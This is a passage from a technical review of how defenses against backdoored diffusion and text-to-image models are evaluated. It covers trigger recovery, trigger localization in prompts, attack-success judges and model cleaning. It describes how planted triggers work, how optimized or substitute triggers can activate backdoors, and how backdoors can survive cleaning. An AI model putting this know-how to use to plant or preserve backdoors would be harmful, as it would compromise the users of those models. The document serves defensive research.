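PureDiffusion came closest to the true trigger in five of the six groups, and TERD did in the other. The gap between them is small for default triggers and large for difficult ones, which is consistent with TERD's loss of detection power on the difficult triggers. Comparisons between rows are less reliable because the triggers differ in strength and size. For example, Elijah's average for VillanDiffusion is lower on the difficult triggers than on the default ones, but that doesn't necessarily mean it recovered them better.

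Truong and Le don't give the norms of the true triggers, so readers can't tell which results beat an all-zero guess, whose distance from a trigger is that trigger's norm. One of the difficult triggers is a stop sign 14 pixels wide, which covers at most 588 values. On DDPMs, Elijah's recovered trigger was 38.7 from the true one, TERD's was 40.3 and PureDiffusion's was 15.6. If the sign's values lie between −1 and 1 and the background is zero, the norm is at most 24.2, and an all-zero guess would have beaten both Elijah and TERD. If the background is −1, which is black on that scale, the norm is at least 49.8, and all three methods beat the all-zero guess.

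The 2024 paper compared only Elijah and PureDiffusion, on ten trigger-target pairs planted with BadDiffusion. PureDiffusion's triggers were closer to the true ones in nine pairs, by margins from 0.9 for the small stop sign to 7.9 for a tree. Truong and Le state that PureDiffusion was closer in every case, but in their table its distance for a warning sign that produces a cat was 31.7, compared with 29.9 for Elijah.

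In that test, PureDiffusion used 30 training rounds for most triggers and more for some difficult ones. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tell whether it is difficult, so these distances may be better than the method would achieve in practice. The 2025 test always used 30 rounds for the multi-step loss and 500 for the comparison loss.

### Different triggers that work

An and colleagues compared pictures of true and recovered triggers side by side and found that the two usually differ, although the recovered ones still activate the backdoor. The model also responds to patterns other than the one the attacker trained it on. An and colleagues don't consider this a problem for Elijah, because its detection relies on the generated images.

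The 2025 results show that a recovered trigger's closeness to the true one can be only loosely related to how well it activates the backdoor. The table gives the L2 distance and attack success rate (ASR) of each recovered trigger on DDPMs.

| Trigger and target | Elijah | TERD | PureDiffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| House, hat | 32.0 / 92% | 12.8 / 96% | 12.7 / 99% |
| House, cat | 29.3 / 91% | 13.9 / 94% | 12.4 / 99.9% |
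| Warning sign 1, cat | 30.3 / 95% | 13.0 / 97% | 12.8 / 99% |
| Warning sign 1, hat | 31.1 / 78% | 39.2 / 0% | 14.3 / 89% |
| Stop sign, 14 pixels, hat | 38.7 / 28% | 40.3 / 0% | 15.6 / 91% |
| Tree, hat | 35.2 / 51% | 41.2 / 0% | 23.3 / 89% |
| Warning sign 2, cat | 36.4 / 12% | 41.2 / 0% | 22.6 / 79% |
| Stop sign, 18 pixels, hat | 40.4 / 0% | 39.9 / 0% | 26.3 / 69% |

Closer triggers tended to work better, but there were large exceptions. For the house and the hat, Elijah's trigger was two and a half times as far from the true one as TERD's, yet its ASR was only four points lower. For the large stop sign, Elijah's trigger also worked more often than PureDiffusion's, which was much closer to the true one.

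TERD's results fall into two groups. The recovered trigger was either about 13 from the true one and had a high success rate, or about 40 away and never worked. The refinement stage may explain this split, because it improves an estimate that is already good enough to produce the target but moves toward the wrong picture when the estimate is poor. Recovery also depended on the target as well as the trigger. TERD recovered the first warning sign when the target was a cat but not when the target was a hat.

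The loss used to recover a trigger can also favor either closeness to the true trigger or a high attack success rate (ASR). With the multi-step loss alone, PureDiffusion's triggers had an ASR of 92.8% and an average distance of 29.8 from the true trigger. With the comparison loss alone, the distance fell to 19.3, but the ASR was only 72.9%. Using both losses in sequence gave an ASR of 93.1% and a distance of 18.3. Ranking the two individual losses by distance alone would therefore give the opposite order from ranking them by ASR alone.

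Even an exact copy of the trigger may not have a high ASR. In the 2024 test, the true warning sign produced the cat in 62.5% of images, while Elijah's version did so in 93.75% and PureDiffusion's in 100%. The true trigger is the pattern used in training, which isn't necessarily the most effective one. Truong and Le suggest that recovered triggers may be easier for the model to recognize because they contain less visual detail.

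In the later paper, Truong and Le used this effect to strengthen attacks by starting from the true trigger and optimizing it further. The optimized trigger worked every time after 20 passes of backdoor training, while the original worked only about 90% of the time after 100. Beyond a certain point, a search for a more effective trigger can therefore move away from the true one.

The ASRs from 2024 are all multiples of 6.25%, which suggests that each was measured on 16 images. With 16 images, an ASR of 87.5% is compatible with a true rate from about 62% to 98%. Separate searches can also give different results. Elijah's trigger for the first warning sign and the hat had an ASR of 18.75% in the 2024 paper and 78% in the 2025 one, while its distance changed only from 35.7 to 31.1. To judge whether a difference of a few units is meaningful, researchers would need to run several searches per model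 from different random starts and report the spread of both ASR and distance.

### When closeness matters

An input filter such as TERD's needs the right pattern, because the gap between clean and triggered noise is proportional to the recovered trigger's cosine similarity to the true one. For the 8 × 8 patch, the true trigger gives a gap of 13.9 standard deviations. The noisy patch in the earlier example, with a similarity of 0.64, gives a gap of 8.9 and about 5 errors per million samples at the best threshold. Yet its L2 distance is worse than that of the empty guess, which gives no filter. The displaced patch has a similarity of 0, so a filter based on it can't separate triggered noise from clean noise, even if the patch happened to activate the backdoor. Cosine similarity is therefore more useful than L2 distance for judging whether a recovered trigger will work in a filter.

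Closeness also matters in forensics. An investigator may want to search stored inputs for the trigger, or check whether two backdoored models share a trigger, which may mean they have the same author. A substitute that only activates the backdoor is not enough for either task. Both depend on the pattern's position, shape and strength, so they require the L2 distance relative to the trigger's norm as well as the cosine similarity.

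For other uses, a recovered trigger only needs to activate the target. A test that looks for nearly identical images works with any pattern that produces them, and a user who keeps getting the same offensive picture has good reason to reject the model. Cleaning can also start from a substitute trigger, but it must also disable the true one. An and colleagues found that a second working trigger can remain after cleaning.

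Testing only whether a recovered trigger works can also mislead, because Jiang and colleagues found that some patterns make even clean models produce similar images. An evaluation should therefore report each recovered trigger's ASR and its distance from the true trigger, along with the true trigger's norm and ASR. A defender in the field, without the true trigger, can check only whether the recovered one works or whether repeated searches find the same pattern. Agreement between searches is encouraging, but they could all have found the same substitute.

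### Finding the trigger in a prompt

With text triggers, the corresponding task is usually localization: finding which words of a suspicious prompt activate the backdoor.

NDDL, the detector that Li and colleagues built on the normal course of generation, localizes triggers by replacing one word at a time. The replacements are words with little meaning, such as "the", "some" and "of". NDDL first tests them on benign prompts and keeps those that barely change its anomaly score S. For each word i of a suspicious prompt p, it then calculates

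Cᵢ = S(p) − median over replacements v of S(p with word i replaced by v)

If a word is part of the trigger, replacing it should make generation look normal again, which lowers S and gives a high Cᵢ. NDDL marks every word whose Cᵢ exceeds a threshold. The median limits the effect of any one unsuitable replacement. For example, the trigger "I like this photo." contains "this", which is also on the initial list of replacements, and replacing the word with itself changes nothing.

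The method assumes that the backdoor fails when one trigger word is missing. If a long trigger still works without one of its words, replacing that word barely lowers S, and NDDL will probably miss it.

Li and colleagues score localization by exact trigger recovery (ETR), the share of triggered prompts in which the method correctly identifies all the trigger tokens. The table shows ETR on Stable Diffusion v1.5, then on XL. Li and colleagues ran T2IShield and NaviT2I themselves to get the scores for those defenses.

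| Trigger | T2IShield | NaviT2I | NDDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token, BadT2I | 86.8% / 90.0% | 96.8% / 97.1% | 98.8% / 98.2% |
| Several tokens, MasqLoRA | 81.3% / 80.6% | 96.8% / 96.5% | 98.5% / 97.2% |
| Special character, RickRolling | 89.2% / 83.2% | 93.3% / 90.2% | 96.0% / 94.5% |
| Sentence, BadT2I | 73.8% / 71.8% | 81.5% / 80.7% | 89.2% / 84.3% |

Sentence triggers are the hardest to recover for all three methods, partly because ETR counts a partly recovered trigger as a failure. If NDDL found each token of a five-token sentence independently with a probability of 98.8%, its rate for single tokens on v1.5, it would find all five in 94% of prompts. The measured rate is 89.2%, so length alone doesn't explain the drop. Words such as "I" and "this" may be harder to recognize as part of a trigger, or the backdoor may sometimes still work when one of them is removed.

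The definition of ETR doesn't specify whether a program fails if it also marks harmless words. If it doesn't fail, a program that marked every word would score 100%. The other reported measure, AUROC, avoids this problem if it compares the scores of trigger tokens with those of other tokens, because a program that scored all tokens the same would get only 0.5. On v1.5, T2IShield's AUROC ranged from 0.755 for sentences to 0.888 for special characters, and NDDL's ranged from 0.888 for sentences to 0.991 for single tokens.

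AUROC doesn't show how many harmless tokens a method marks at its chosen threshold. In a prompt with 5 trigger tokens and 45 others, a false positive rate of 10% would mean marking four or five harmless tokens. An investigator would need to know that number to judge whether the marked tokens reveal the trigger or only narrow the search.

Localization was less accurate on models that use a transformer instead of a U-Net. NDDL's ETR was 87.5% on Stable Diffusion v3.5 and 87.1% on PixArt-α, compared with 75.5% and 78.2% for NaviT2I. None of these tests covers a trigger such as IBA's, which is a sentence structure. Measuring recovery of such a trigger would require a different definition of success, because no particular set of words would be the correct answer and replacing one word might leave the structure intact.

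## How attack success is judged in generated images

The attack success rate (ASR) for a backdoored diffusion model depends on the judge as well as the attack, because a person or program has to decide whether each generated image counts as a success. Different judges can therefore report very different ASRs for the same set of images. Successes are easier to count for a backdoored image classifier, whose output is a label that either matches the attacker's choice or doesn't.

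### Comparing pixels with a preset picture

When the target is a single preset picture, the simplest measure of success is the mean squared error (MSE) between its pixel values and those of the output. Chou and colleagues used MSE to measure VillanDiffusion's success. Calculating an attack success rate (ASR) from MSE requires a cutoff. *DiffSafeMerge* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which presents a defense for people who combine the weights of several downloaded models into one, counts a triggered image as a success if its MSE is below 0.05.

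Very different sets of images can have the same average MSE. In one of Chou and colleagues' BadDiffusion experiments, with 5% of the training data poisoned, the average was 0.053. If every image had that error, a cutoff of 0.05 would give an ASR of 0% and a cutoff of 0.06 would give 100%. If the images were a mixture of perfect copies and unrelated pictures, both cutoffs would probably give the same ASR, between 0% and 100%.

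The same MSE cutoff is also stricter on a wider pixel scale. With values from 0 to 1, an MSE of 0.05 corresponds to a typical error of 0.22, or 22% of the range. With values from −1 to 1, the same error is 11% of the range. An ASR based on MSE is hard to interpret unless the paper gives both the cutoff and the scale.

Even a sensible MSE cutoff can give the wrong result. If the target is a white object covering 4% of a black background, an entirely black image has an MSE of 0.04 and passes, although the object is missing. A copy that is perfect except for being 0.25 too bright everywhere has an MSE of 0.0625 and fails, although it is easily recognizable.

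The structural similarity index (SSIM) is more tolerant of changes in brightness. It slides a small window over both pictures and computes

SSIM = (2μₓμᵧ + c₁)(2σₓᵧ + c₂) / [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + c₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + c₂)]

where μ is the mean and σ² the variance of the values in the window, σₓᵧ is the covariance of the two pictures, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The average over all windows is 1 for identical pictures and near 0 for unrelated ones. In a window where the target's mean is 0.5, the copy that is too bright by 0.25 scores 0.92. But SSIM doesn't solve the problem of the black image, because every window that contains only background scores 1.

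Both measures suit only fixed-image targets and, if the evaluator crops the image first, patches in a known position.

### Classifiers and CLIP

When the attack's target is an object, an evaluator can run a pretrained classifier on each image and count a success if the predicted class is the target. Many such classifiers were trained on ImageNet, whose 1,000 classes include several types of domestic cat, so the evaluator has to decide which classes count as "cat". The classifier also ranks classes for the image as a whole, so it may label a cat on a sofa as a sofa. This makes it poorly suited to attacks that are meant to add an object and keep the original one.

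Patches and styles usually have no ImageNet class, so an evaluator has to train a classifier for them, as Zhai and colleagues did for BadT2I. The classifier is most reliable on images like those it was trained on. If a defense leaves a faint or distorted patch, the resulting image resembles neither training class, and the classifier could label it as either one.

CLIP needs no training for a new target, because it can compare an image with any text. The score, s(image, text), is the cosine similarity of the image and text vectors. A single value of s is hard to interpret, since unrelated images and captions often have positive similarities. An evaluator can instead count a success when s(image, "a photo of a cat") is higher than s(image, "a photo of a dog"). This works for objects and many styles, but it forces a choice between the two texts, so a picture of an empty beach counts as a cat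 if it is slightly closer to that caption. CLIP is also weak at counting, which matters if the target is three dogs instead of one.

The early versions of Stable Diffusion use CLIP's text encoder, which is the part that RickRolling changes. An evaluator who scores images with CLIP therefore needs a separate, clean copy of the encoder, because reusing the model's own would mean judging the attack with a component that the attacker had altered.

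### Yes-or-no questions for GPT-4o

A multimodal language model, which accepts images as well as text, can judge any target that a question can describe. Lin and colleagues use GPT-4o in this way for their benchmark. In outline, the procedure has four steps:

1. The evaluator runs the backdoored model on clean prompts and on the same prompts with the trigger.
2. Each prompt becomes a list of yes-or-no questions about what the image should contain.
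3. GPT-4o receives the image and answers the questions.
4. The evaluator turns the answers into three percentages.

The three metrics are attack success rate (ASR); PSR, the share of the prompt's other details that still appear; and accuracy on clean prompts (ACC), the share of requested details that appear when the prompt contains no trigger.

Suppose the backdoor turns dogs into cats and the clean prompt is "a dog catching a red frisbee on a beach at sunset". The model responds to the triggered version with an image of a cat on a beach at noon, with a red frisbee in the sand. The answer to "Is there a cat?" is yes, so the image counts toward ASR. It also shows three of the prompt's five other details (the frisbee, its color and the beach, but not the catching or the sunset), so its PSR is 60%. The model responds to the clean prompt with an image that shows everything but the sunset. That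 is five of six details, now counting the dog, so the image's ACC is 83%.

The question "Is there a cat?" can't distinguish an attack that replaces a dog with a cat from one that adds a cat next to the dog. A stricter test would also check whether the dog is gone. Dependent questions can distort PSR, because an image with no frisbee also loses the point for the frisbee's color.

The table gives Lin and colleagues' scores for attacks on Stable Diffusion v1.5. BiBadDiff, unlike the others, poisons only the training data.

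| Attack | ASR | PSR | ACC |
|---|---|---|---|
| RickRolling, replaces the whole prompt | 96.8% | 5.5% | 83.4% |
| RickRolling, adds a style | 96.3% | 65.9% | 86.2% |
| BadT2I, patch | 99.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |
| BadT2I, style | 91.3% | 90.7% | 84.8% |
| BadT2I, object | 40.3% | 82.2% | 83.9% |
| PaaS with Textual Inversion | 88.7% | 30.3% | 84.3% |
| PaaS with DreamBooth | 51.3% | 60.2% | 70.9% |
| EvilEdit | 61.1% | 85.3% | 83.0% |
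| BiBadDiff | 34.1% | 25.7% | 19.5% |

The two versions of RickRolling have almost the same ASR, but one ignores nearly all the rest of the prompt, while the other keeps about two thirds of it. BiBadDiff's low ACC means its model has largely stopped following clean prompts, which a user would notice at once. The other ACC values are harder to interpret without the unmodified model's score, because even unmodified Stable Diffusion misses details.

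A less obvious problem with PSR is that failed attacks score well on it. When the trigger doesn't work, the model draws the dog on the beach with most of the other details. If PSR averages over all triggered images, a backdoor that never activated would have an excellent PSR. BadT2I's object attack comes close to this on Stable Diffusion v2.0, with an ASR of only 8.3% and a PSR of 92.0%.

The published scores put bounds on how much of the prompt the successful images kept. For EvilEdit on v1.5, 38.9% of images failed to show the cat. Even if those images kept every other detail, the successful ones must have kept at least (85.3 − 38.9)/61.1, or 76%, of theirs. The same calculation gives at least 56% for BadT2I's object attack on v1.5, but only 3% on v2.0, which is too low to be much use. For RickRolling's replacement attack, successful images kept at most 5.7%. Reporting PSR for successful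 images only would make these calculations unnecessary.

### When two judges score the same attack

Lin and colleagues also judged the object attacks with ViT, a vision transformer that classifies images. EvilEdit's ASR was 37.1% with ViT and 61.1% with GPT-4o. The ASR of BadT2I's object attack was 24.8% with ViT and 40.3% with GPT-4o.

Both judges rank EvilEdit above BadT2I, but they disagree on how often EvilEdit works. It succeeds on most prompts according to GPT-4o and fails on most according to ViT. This 24-point difference in ASR is about as large as the difference between EvilEdit and BadT2I's object attack under GPT-4o.

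If both judges scored the same images, they disagreed on at least 24% of EvilEdit's, so at least one judge was wrong on 12% or more. ViT's count is about 61% of GPT-4o's in both cases (37.1/61.1 and 24.8/40.3). This pattern could arise if ViT missed roughly two in five real cats because other things in the scene received the top label, or if GPT-4o was lenient and accepted animals halfway between dog and cat. Only human labels for a sample of the disputed images could show which explanation is right.

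Comparing ASRs across papers is therefore risky when the judges differ. Before any defense is applied, EvilEdit has an ASR of 37% when judged with ViT and 61% when judged with GPT-4o.

### How often clean images pass

Judges also find the target in images that no backdoor has affected. Let h be the share of successful attacks that the judge accepts and f the share of other images that it accepts by mistake or because they happen to show the target anyway. Then

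measured ASR = true ASR × h + (1 − true ASR) × f

true ASR = (measured ASR − f) / (h − f)

Suppose the target is a black-and-white style and the test prompts describe portraits, some of which a clean model would render in black and white anyway. If the evaluation counts 15% of images as successes when the backdoor fails (f) and 95% when it works (h), a measured attack success rate (ASR) of 40% corresponds to a true rate of 31%. The measured ASR would still be 15% if the backdoor had never worked or had been perfectly removed.

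An evaluator can estimate f by running the same triggered prompts through the model as it was before the attack. Clean prompts are a weaker control because the trigger's own words may change the image. The test requires one more batch of images but not the backdoored model. ASR tables often don't include it.

*UIBDiffusion* (2024), which presents an attack with a nearly invisible noise trigger, includes a comparable control for SSIM. The SSIM between a clean model's images and the target is 0.00038. At a poison rate of 5%, it is 0.98 for UIBDiffusion and 0.69 for BadDiffusion, so almost all of the similarity evidently comes from the backdoor. A chance match is much more likely when the target is a common object or style rather than a fixed picture.

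The control matters most when the measured ASR is close to zero. Zhang and colleagues measured an ASR of 0.2% for an ordinary merge of two backdoored models. They appear to have tested 1,024 images per random seed, so this would be two images. One image they show did match the target, a picture of a hat. If they had not shown it, two matches without a count for a clean model would be weak evidence of a surviving backdoor, because a plain, bright picture could also fall under the cutoff.

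For their own defense, they found no matches in 3,072 images for each target on CIFAR-10 and none in 768 images on CelebA-HQ. They report 95% upper limits of 0.125% and 0.498%, calculated with the Wilson interval, which still gives a useful limit when the count is zero. These limits cover only sampling error, so they don't account for recognizable but distorted copies of the target, such as one with an MSE of 0.06, which would count as a failed attack.

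A clean-model control can't reveal every error either. If GPT-4o counts creatures that are half dog and half cat as successful attacks, the control won't reveal the mistake, because a clean model rarely generates them. The control measures how often the target appears by chance, so human labels are needed for the borderline images that a partly successful attack produces.

### Agreement with human judges

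Several evaluations from 2026 compare multimodal judges with people. None of them involves backdoors, but the judges do similar work. In *GenOlympiad* (2026), a benchmark for image generators, a judge based on Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same pass or fail verdict as human annotators on 348 of 365 questions (95.3%). On 117 questions that required the model to ground its answer in evidence, it matched the human answer only 68.4% of the time when simply asked, but 91.5% of the time with a separate grounding step.

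Like a detector's accuracy, agreement can be high just because one answer is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

*SciGen-Verifier* (2026), which checks scientific images, reports that one automated judge agreed with experts on 95.3% of 300 cases, with a κ of 0.79. These figures imply that about 78% agreement would be expected by chance, so 95.3% is a smaller improvement over chance than it may seem. The experts' agreement with each other was only slightly better, with a κ of 0.83. However, the reference labels came only from cases where all three experts agreed, which are probably easier to judge.

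*Modality Maturity Index* (2026) found much lower agreement. The model and the human annotators agreed on 66.5% of 415 image judgments, compared with about 53% expected by chance. Scott's π, a statistic similar to κ, was 0.28. Part of the gap may come from the format, since the annotators gave a yes-or-no verdict for each output and the model judges' native output was different.

Some of this spread seems to depend on what the judge has to look for. In *Search Beyond What Can Be Taught* (2026), a Gemini 3 Flash judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.87 with human labels on 500 prompt-image pairs. Agreement was closest for prompts about objects and weaker for text inside images, where single letters and fine layout matter. By analogy, a modern judge should be fairly reliable at detecting whether an image contains a cat. Its reliability is more doubtful for a small patch in a corner, a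 logo or a faint pattern over the whole image, and pixel comparison or a trained classifier may do better in those cases.

Asking a model yes-or-no questions seems to be better than asking it for a score. *MDMR-Bench* (2026) had four models judge the same images both ways, and for most aspects of the images, the models agreed with one another substantially more on the questions. But models that agree can still be wrong. In *EnterpriseClawBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on workplace tasks, two models' scores for visual work had a rank correlation of 0.87. The correlation between one of those models and people was −0.26. That comparison covered only 24 items, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.2, and even 0.2 would be poor.

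### Replacing the judge

The first version of Lin and colleagues' abstract names GPT-4o as the judge, while the version published at NeurIPS 2025 refers only to a multimodal large language model. The procedure can use another model, but GPT-4o produced the published ASRs. OpenAI hosts GPT-4o and hasn't released its weights, so nobody outside the company can repeat the measurement once OpenAI withdraws the version used.

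In one test, rerunning the AI judge or replacing it with another model had little effect on agreement with human judges. *InfoEdit* (2026), a benchmark for editing infographics, ran Gemini 3.1 Pro five times on the same 800 outputs from each of two image models. The standard deviation of its agreement with the human majority was under one percentage point. Replacing Gemini with Claude Opus 4.7, from another company, lowered agreement from 92.0% to 91.4% for one image model and from 93.4% to 92.8% for the other.

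The two judges' success rates aren't interchangeable, even though both judges agree well with people. A judge that agrees with people on 92% of images can overstate ASR by 8 points if all its errors are false successes, or understate it by 8 points if they are all missed successes. Two judges with the agreement rates in InfoEdit could therefore report ASRs almost 17 points apart on the same images.

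Agreement between the old and new judges on the same images is more useful, because their ASRs can't differ by more than their rate of disagreement. In *GenOlympiad*, three judges agreed with one another on more than 96% of questions, so any two of their pass rates differed by less than 4 percentage points.

An evaluator who has kept the old images can score them again with a new judge to measure how much the attack success rate (ASR) changes. If the two judges disagree on 5% of 400 images, the standard error of the difference between their ASRs is about 1 point. Generating 400 new images for the new judge would raise it to about 3.5 points for an ASR near 50%, because the images would differ as well as the judge. Other researchers can make this comparison only if the generated images are published with the judge's verdict on each one, its exact model version and the questions it was given.

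## What cleaning removes and what it damages

Cleaning is hard because it must stop the trigger from working while the model goes on generating good images from clean inputs. Setting every weight to zero would disable the backdoor, but it would also destroy the model. An evaluation therefore needs to measure both the fall in ASR and the damage to the model. Either measure can mislead if a table reports only the change, without the values before and after.

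### The fall in ASR depends on the start

Papers report the change in ASR in two ways. If A₀ is the ASR before cleaning and A₁ the ASR after it:

absolute change = A₁ − A₀

relative change = (A₁ − A₀) / A₀

| ASR before | ASR after | Absolute change | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4% | −96 points | −0.96 |
| 50% | 2% | −48 points | −0.96 |
| 50% | 0% | −50 points | −1.00 |
| 100% | 50% | −50 points | −0.50 |

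The last two rows have the same absolute change, but in one the backdoor is gone and in the other it still works half the time. The first two rows have the same relative change, but the attack still succeeds on twice as many triggered inputs in the first. Users mostly want to know the ASR after cleaning. Neither change gives that without the starting value, except that a relative change of exactly −1 always means an ASR of zero.

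Even perfect cleaning can leave the ASR above zero, because a clean model's images sometimes show the target too. If the target is any horse and a clean CIFAR-10 model generates horses 10% of the time, perfect cleaning would lower the ASR from 100% to about 10%, a relative change of −0.90.

### Three measures of damage

The usual measure of damage is FID. To compute it, an evaluator passes two sets of images through Inception, an image classifier, and records 2,048 feature values for each image. FID then treats each set as a Gaussian cloud with a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ:

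FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + trace(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

With a single feature, FID would be (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)², so it rises when the average image changes or when the images become more or less varied.

FID does not depend on which image belongs to which prompt. If a damaged text-to-image model swapped the images between prompts, the FID would not change, but the CLIP score on clean prompts would fall. The CLIP score is the average cosine similarity between CLIP's vector for each image and its vector for the prompt, and higher is better. It is a weak measure of image quality, because a blurred dog with an extra leg can still match "a dog" well.

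LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) measures how different two images look. A pretrained network computes features for both images at several layers, and LPIPS is a weighted sum of the squared differences between those features. To measure damage, an evaluator can generate one image with the original model and one with the cleaned model, using the same prompt and starting noise, and compare the two. A low LPIPS means that cleaning barely changed the images. A high LPIPS is harder to interpret, because the score also rises when the cleaned model produces a different but equally good image.

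Lin and colleagues use all three measures in their benchmark, along with ACC. Damage measures also help evaluators check a suspiciously low ASR. If a cleaned model generated only blank images, its ASR, PSR and ACC would all fall to zero, and an evaluator who looked only at the ASR would think the defense was perfect. A crash in the program that generates or judges the images would produce the same three zeros, so an evaluator who finds them should look at the images before drawing a conclusion.

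### Why FID needs many images

FID is too high on average when the sample is small. Even if a model's images had the same distribution as the real ones, and so a true FID of zero, the mean of N generated images would differ slightly from the true mean. On average, this would add the total variance of the features divided by N to the first term. Errors in the covariance matrix add an excess that also shrinks as N grows. An and colleagues used 2,048 images for Elijah, while Jiang and colleagues used 10,000 for Diff-Cleanse, so the excess is roughly five times as large for Elijah. An FID from one paper therefore can't serve as a baseline for the other, even for the same model.

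An and colleagues chose the smaller number of images to save computing time. They argue that it is sufficient because they use the same number before and after cleaning each model. A similar excess in both FIDs does cancel when one is subtracted from the other, but they report the relative change, which also divides by the FID before cleaning, so the excess still distorts the result.

Measuring FID on a small sample makes the damage from cleaning look smaller in relative terms. Suppose cleaning raises the true FID from 10 to 13, an increase of 30%. If using 10,000 images adds 4 to both values, the measured FID rises from 14 to 17, an increase of 21%. If using 2,048 images adds 20, it rises from 30 to 33, an increase of 10%.

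### Elijah's three loss terms

Elijah cleans a model by training it further on a loss with three parts. M is the model during cleaning, F is a frozen copy from before it, τ is the recovered trigger and ε is random noise:

L₁ = average of ‖M(ε + τ) − F(ε)‖

L₂ = average of ‖M(ε) − F(ε)‖

L₃ = the ordinary denoising loss on clean images

L₁ removes the shift that the trigger causes, and L₂ keeps the predictions on clean noise unchanged. Both apply only at the first generation step. L₃ also covers the other steps and keeps the model good at its normal task.

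The table shows the relative changes that An and colleagues report. SSIM here measures similarity to the target image.

| Attack and model | ASR | SSIM | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion, DDPM, CIFAR-10 | −1.00 | −0.99 | 0.00 |
| BadDiffusion, DDPM, CelebA-HQ | −1.00 | −1.00 | +0.10 |
| TrojDiff, DDPM, CIFAR-10 | −1.00 | −0.96 | +0.04 |
| TrojDiff, DDIM, CIFAR-10 | −1.00 | −0.96 | +0.03 |
| VillanDiffusion, score-based, CIFAR-10 | −0.96 | −0.90 | +0.17 |
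| VillanDiffusion, latent diffusion, CelebA-HQ | −1.00 | −0.99 | −0.31 |
| VillanDiffusion, ODE samplers, CIFAR-10 | −1.00 | −1.00 | +0.17 |
| Average | −0.99 | −0.97 | +0.03 |

The ASR results are strong, and the fall in SSIM supports them because it rules out that the models still generate the target with just enough distortion to fail the ASR cutoff. The values are rounded, so if the ASR started at 100%, a change of −1.00 could still leave up to about 10 successes in 2,048 images.

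The average FID change of 0.03 understates the damage to most models because it includes the latent diffusion models, whose FID fell by 31%. Without them, FID rose by 8.5% on average, and by 17% for two groups. An and colleagues suggest that some of these models are more sensitive to training on a small dataset.

The 31% improvement from cleaning is relative to the backdoored model, and the attack may have damaged that model's ordinary images. Adding the FID of a clean model trained in the same way would show how much of the original quality cleaning restored.

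An and colleagues also fine-tuned the backdoored model on 10% of the clean data without the first two terms of Elijah's loss. The ASR stayed close to 100%, while the full loss brought it to zero within five passes through the data. This makes sense because ordinary training draws its noise from N(0, I), which almost never produces anything like a triggered input, so it does little to change the model's response to the trigger. A company that fine-tunes a downloaded model on its own pictures shouldn't expect that to remove a backdoor.

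### A second trigger after cleaning

In the paper's most instructive experiment, An and colleagues took a model with a BadDiffusion backdoor, in which a stop sign in the input noise produces a picture of a hat, and trained it with L₁ and L₂ but not L₃. After 20 updates, noise containing the true stop sign no longer produced the hat, so by the usual measure the backdoor was gone.

An and colleagues then ran trigger inversion again on the cleaned model and found another pattern that still produced the hat. The training had removed the network's response to one pattern, or patterns much like it, at one step. It had probably not changed the later steps, where the network gradually turns a shifted picture into the target, so any other pattern that could start the process would still work. They considered training for longer, but expected many more updates to harm the ordinary images, so they added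 L₃ instead.

An ASR of zero for the true trigger is weak evidence that cleaning has removed a backdoor, because it shows only that one way of activating the backdoor no longer works. This matters particularly for Elijah and similar methods, which train against a recovered trigger. That trigger usually differs from the true one, so the model usually had at least two working triggers before cleaning. The results for Elijah's full loss don't include an ASR for triggers recovered after cleaning, so it is unclear whether adding L₃ solved the problem.

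A better test would search the cleaned model for new triggers from several random starts and report the ASR of the best one found. In a laboratory, the evaluator knows the target, so the search can minimize the distance between the generated images and the hat. This search is stronger than one a defender could run, and closer to what the original attacker might try. It should also use a different loss from the one used for cleaning, because a model trained to make Elijah's inversion loss uninformative could make Elijah's search fail while still containing the backdoor.

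As a control, the evaluator should run the same search on a model that was never backdoored, because a search with enough freedom might partly succeed there too. If the search produces the hat in 60% of the cleaned model's images and in none of the control's, the backdoor has survived. If it fails on both models, that is some evidence that the cleaning worked, though a better search could still succeed.

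### Pruning channels

Diff-Cleanse removes parts of the network instead of training them to behave differently. Each layer of the network computes many feature maps, called channels, and Jiang and colleagues assume that a backdoor relies on a few of them more than ordinary generation does. To find those channels, they estimate how much the denoising loss L would change if a channel's weights θₖ were zero:

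importance = Σ |θₖ × ∂L/∂θₖ|

For example, a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.2 adds 0.1 to its channel's score. Diff-Cleanse computes the score once for clean inputs and once for inputs with the recovered trigger, using only about the noisiest 5% of steps. It then deletes the 1% to 2% of channels in each layer whose triggered score most exceeds their clean score.

Deleting channels also harms ordinary images, so the model then needs fine-tuning. Jiang and colleagues fine-tune it on images that the model itself generated (6,000 for CIFAR-10), using a loss that also rewards agreement with the unpruned model on clean inputs. The agreement term reduced the damage in every group they tested. For BadDiffusion on CIFAR-10, it lowered the rise in FID from 5.81 to 3.96.

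The Diff-Cleanse paper compares its method with Diff-Pruning, which deletes the channels that matter least for clean images and doesn't use the trigger. Diff-Pruning had to delete between 5% and 13% of the channels to remove the backdoors, and FID rose by 4.4 to 8.5, compared with 2.8 to 4.1 for Diff-Cleanse. These must be absolute changes, since a relative change of 2.8 would mean that FID had almost quadrupled. They can't be compared with Elijah's 0.03 without the starting FIDs, because a rise of 3.5 points would be 23% for a model that started at 15 but only 7% for one that started at 50.

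The ASR changes are more ambiguous because they could be relative or absolute. They range from −1.00 for BadDiffusion to −0.78 for TrojDiff on CelebA faces with the DDIM sampler. If −0.78 is relative, the backdoor still works 22% as often as it did before cleaning. If it is absolute, cleaning may have completely removed a backdoor that originally worked 78% of the time.

Diff-Pruning's ASR change matches Diff-Cleanse's to two decimals in all ten groups of models. Two such different methods are unlikely to leave the same nonzero ASR by chance. But if both reduced the ASR to zero, their absolute changes would have to match, because each would equal the starting ASR with a minus sign. Jiang and colleagues also state that both methods can fully remove the backdoor, so the reported changes are more likely absolute. They did not publish the ASR before and after cleaning, which would have settled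 the question.

Their cutoff for fixed-image targets is also strict: an output counts as the target only if its mean squared error is below 0.001. A cleaned model that still generated the hat with slightly wrong colors would therefore have an ASR of zero. A looser cutoff, or SSIM as in An and colleagues' evaluation, would show that the backdoor still works.

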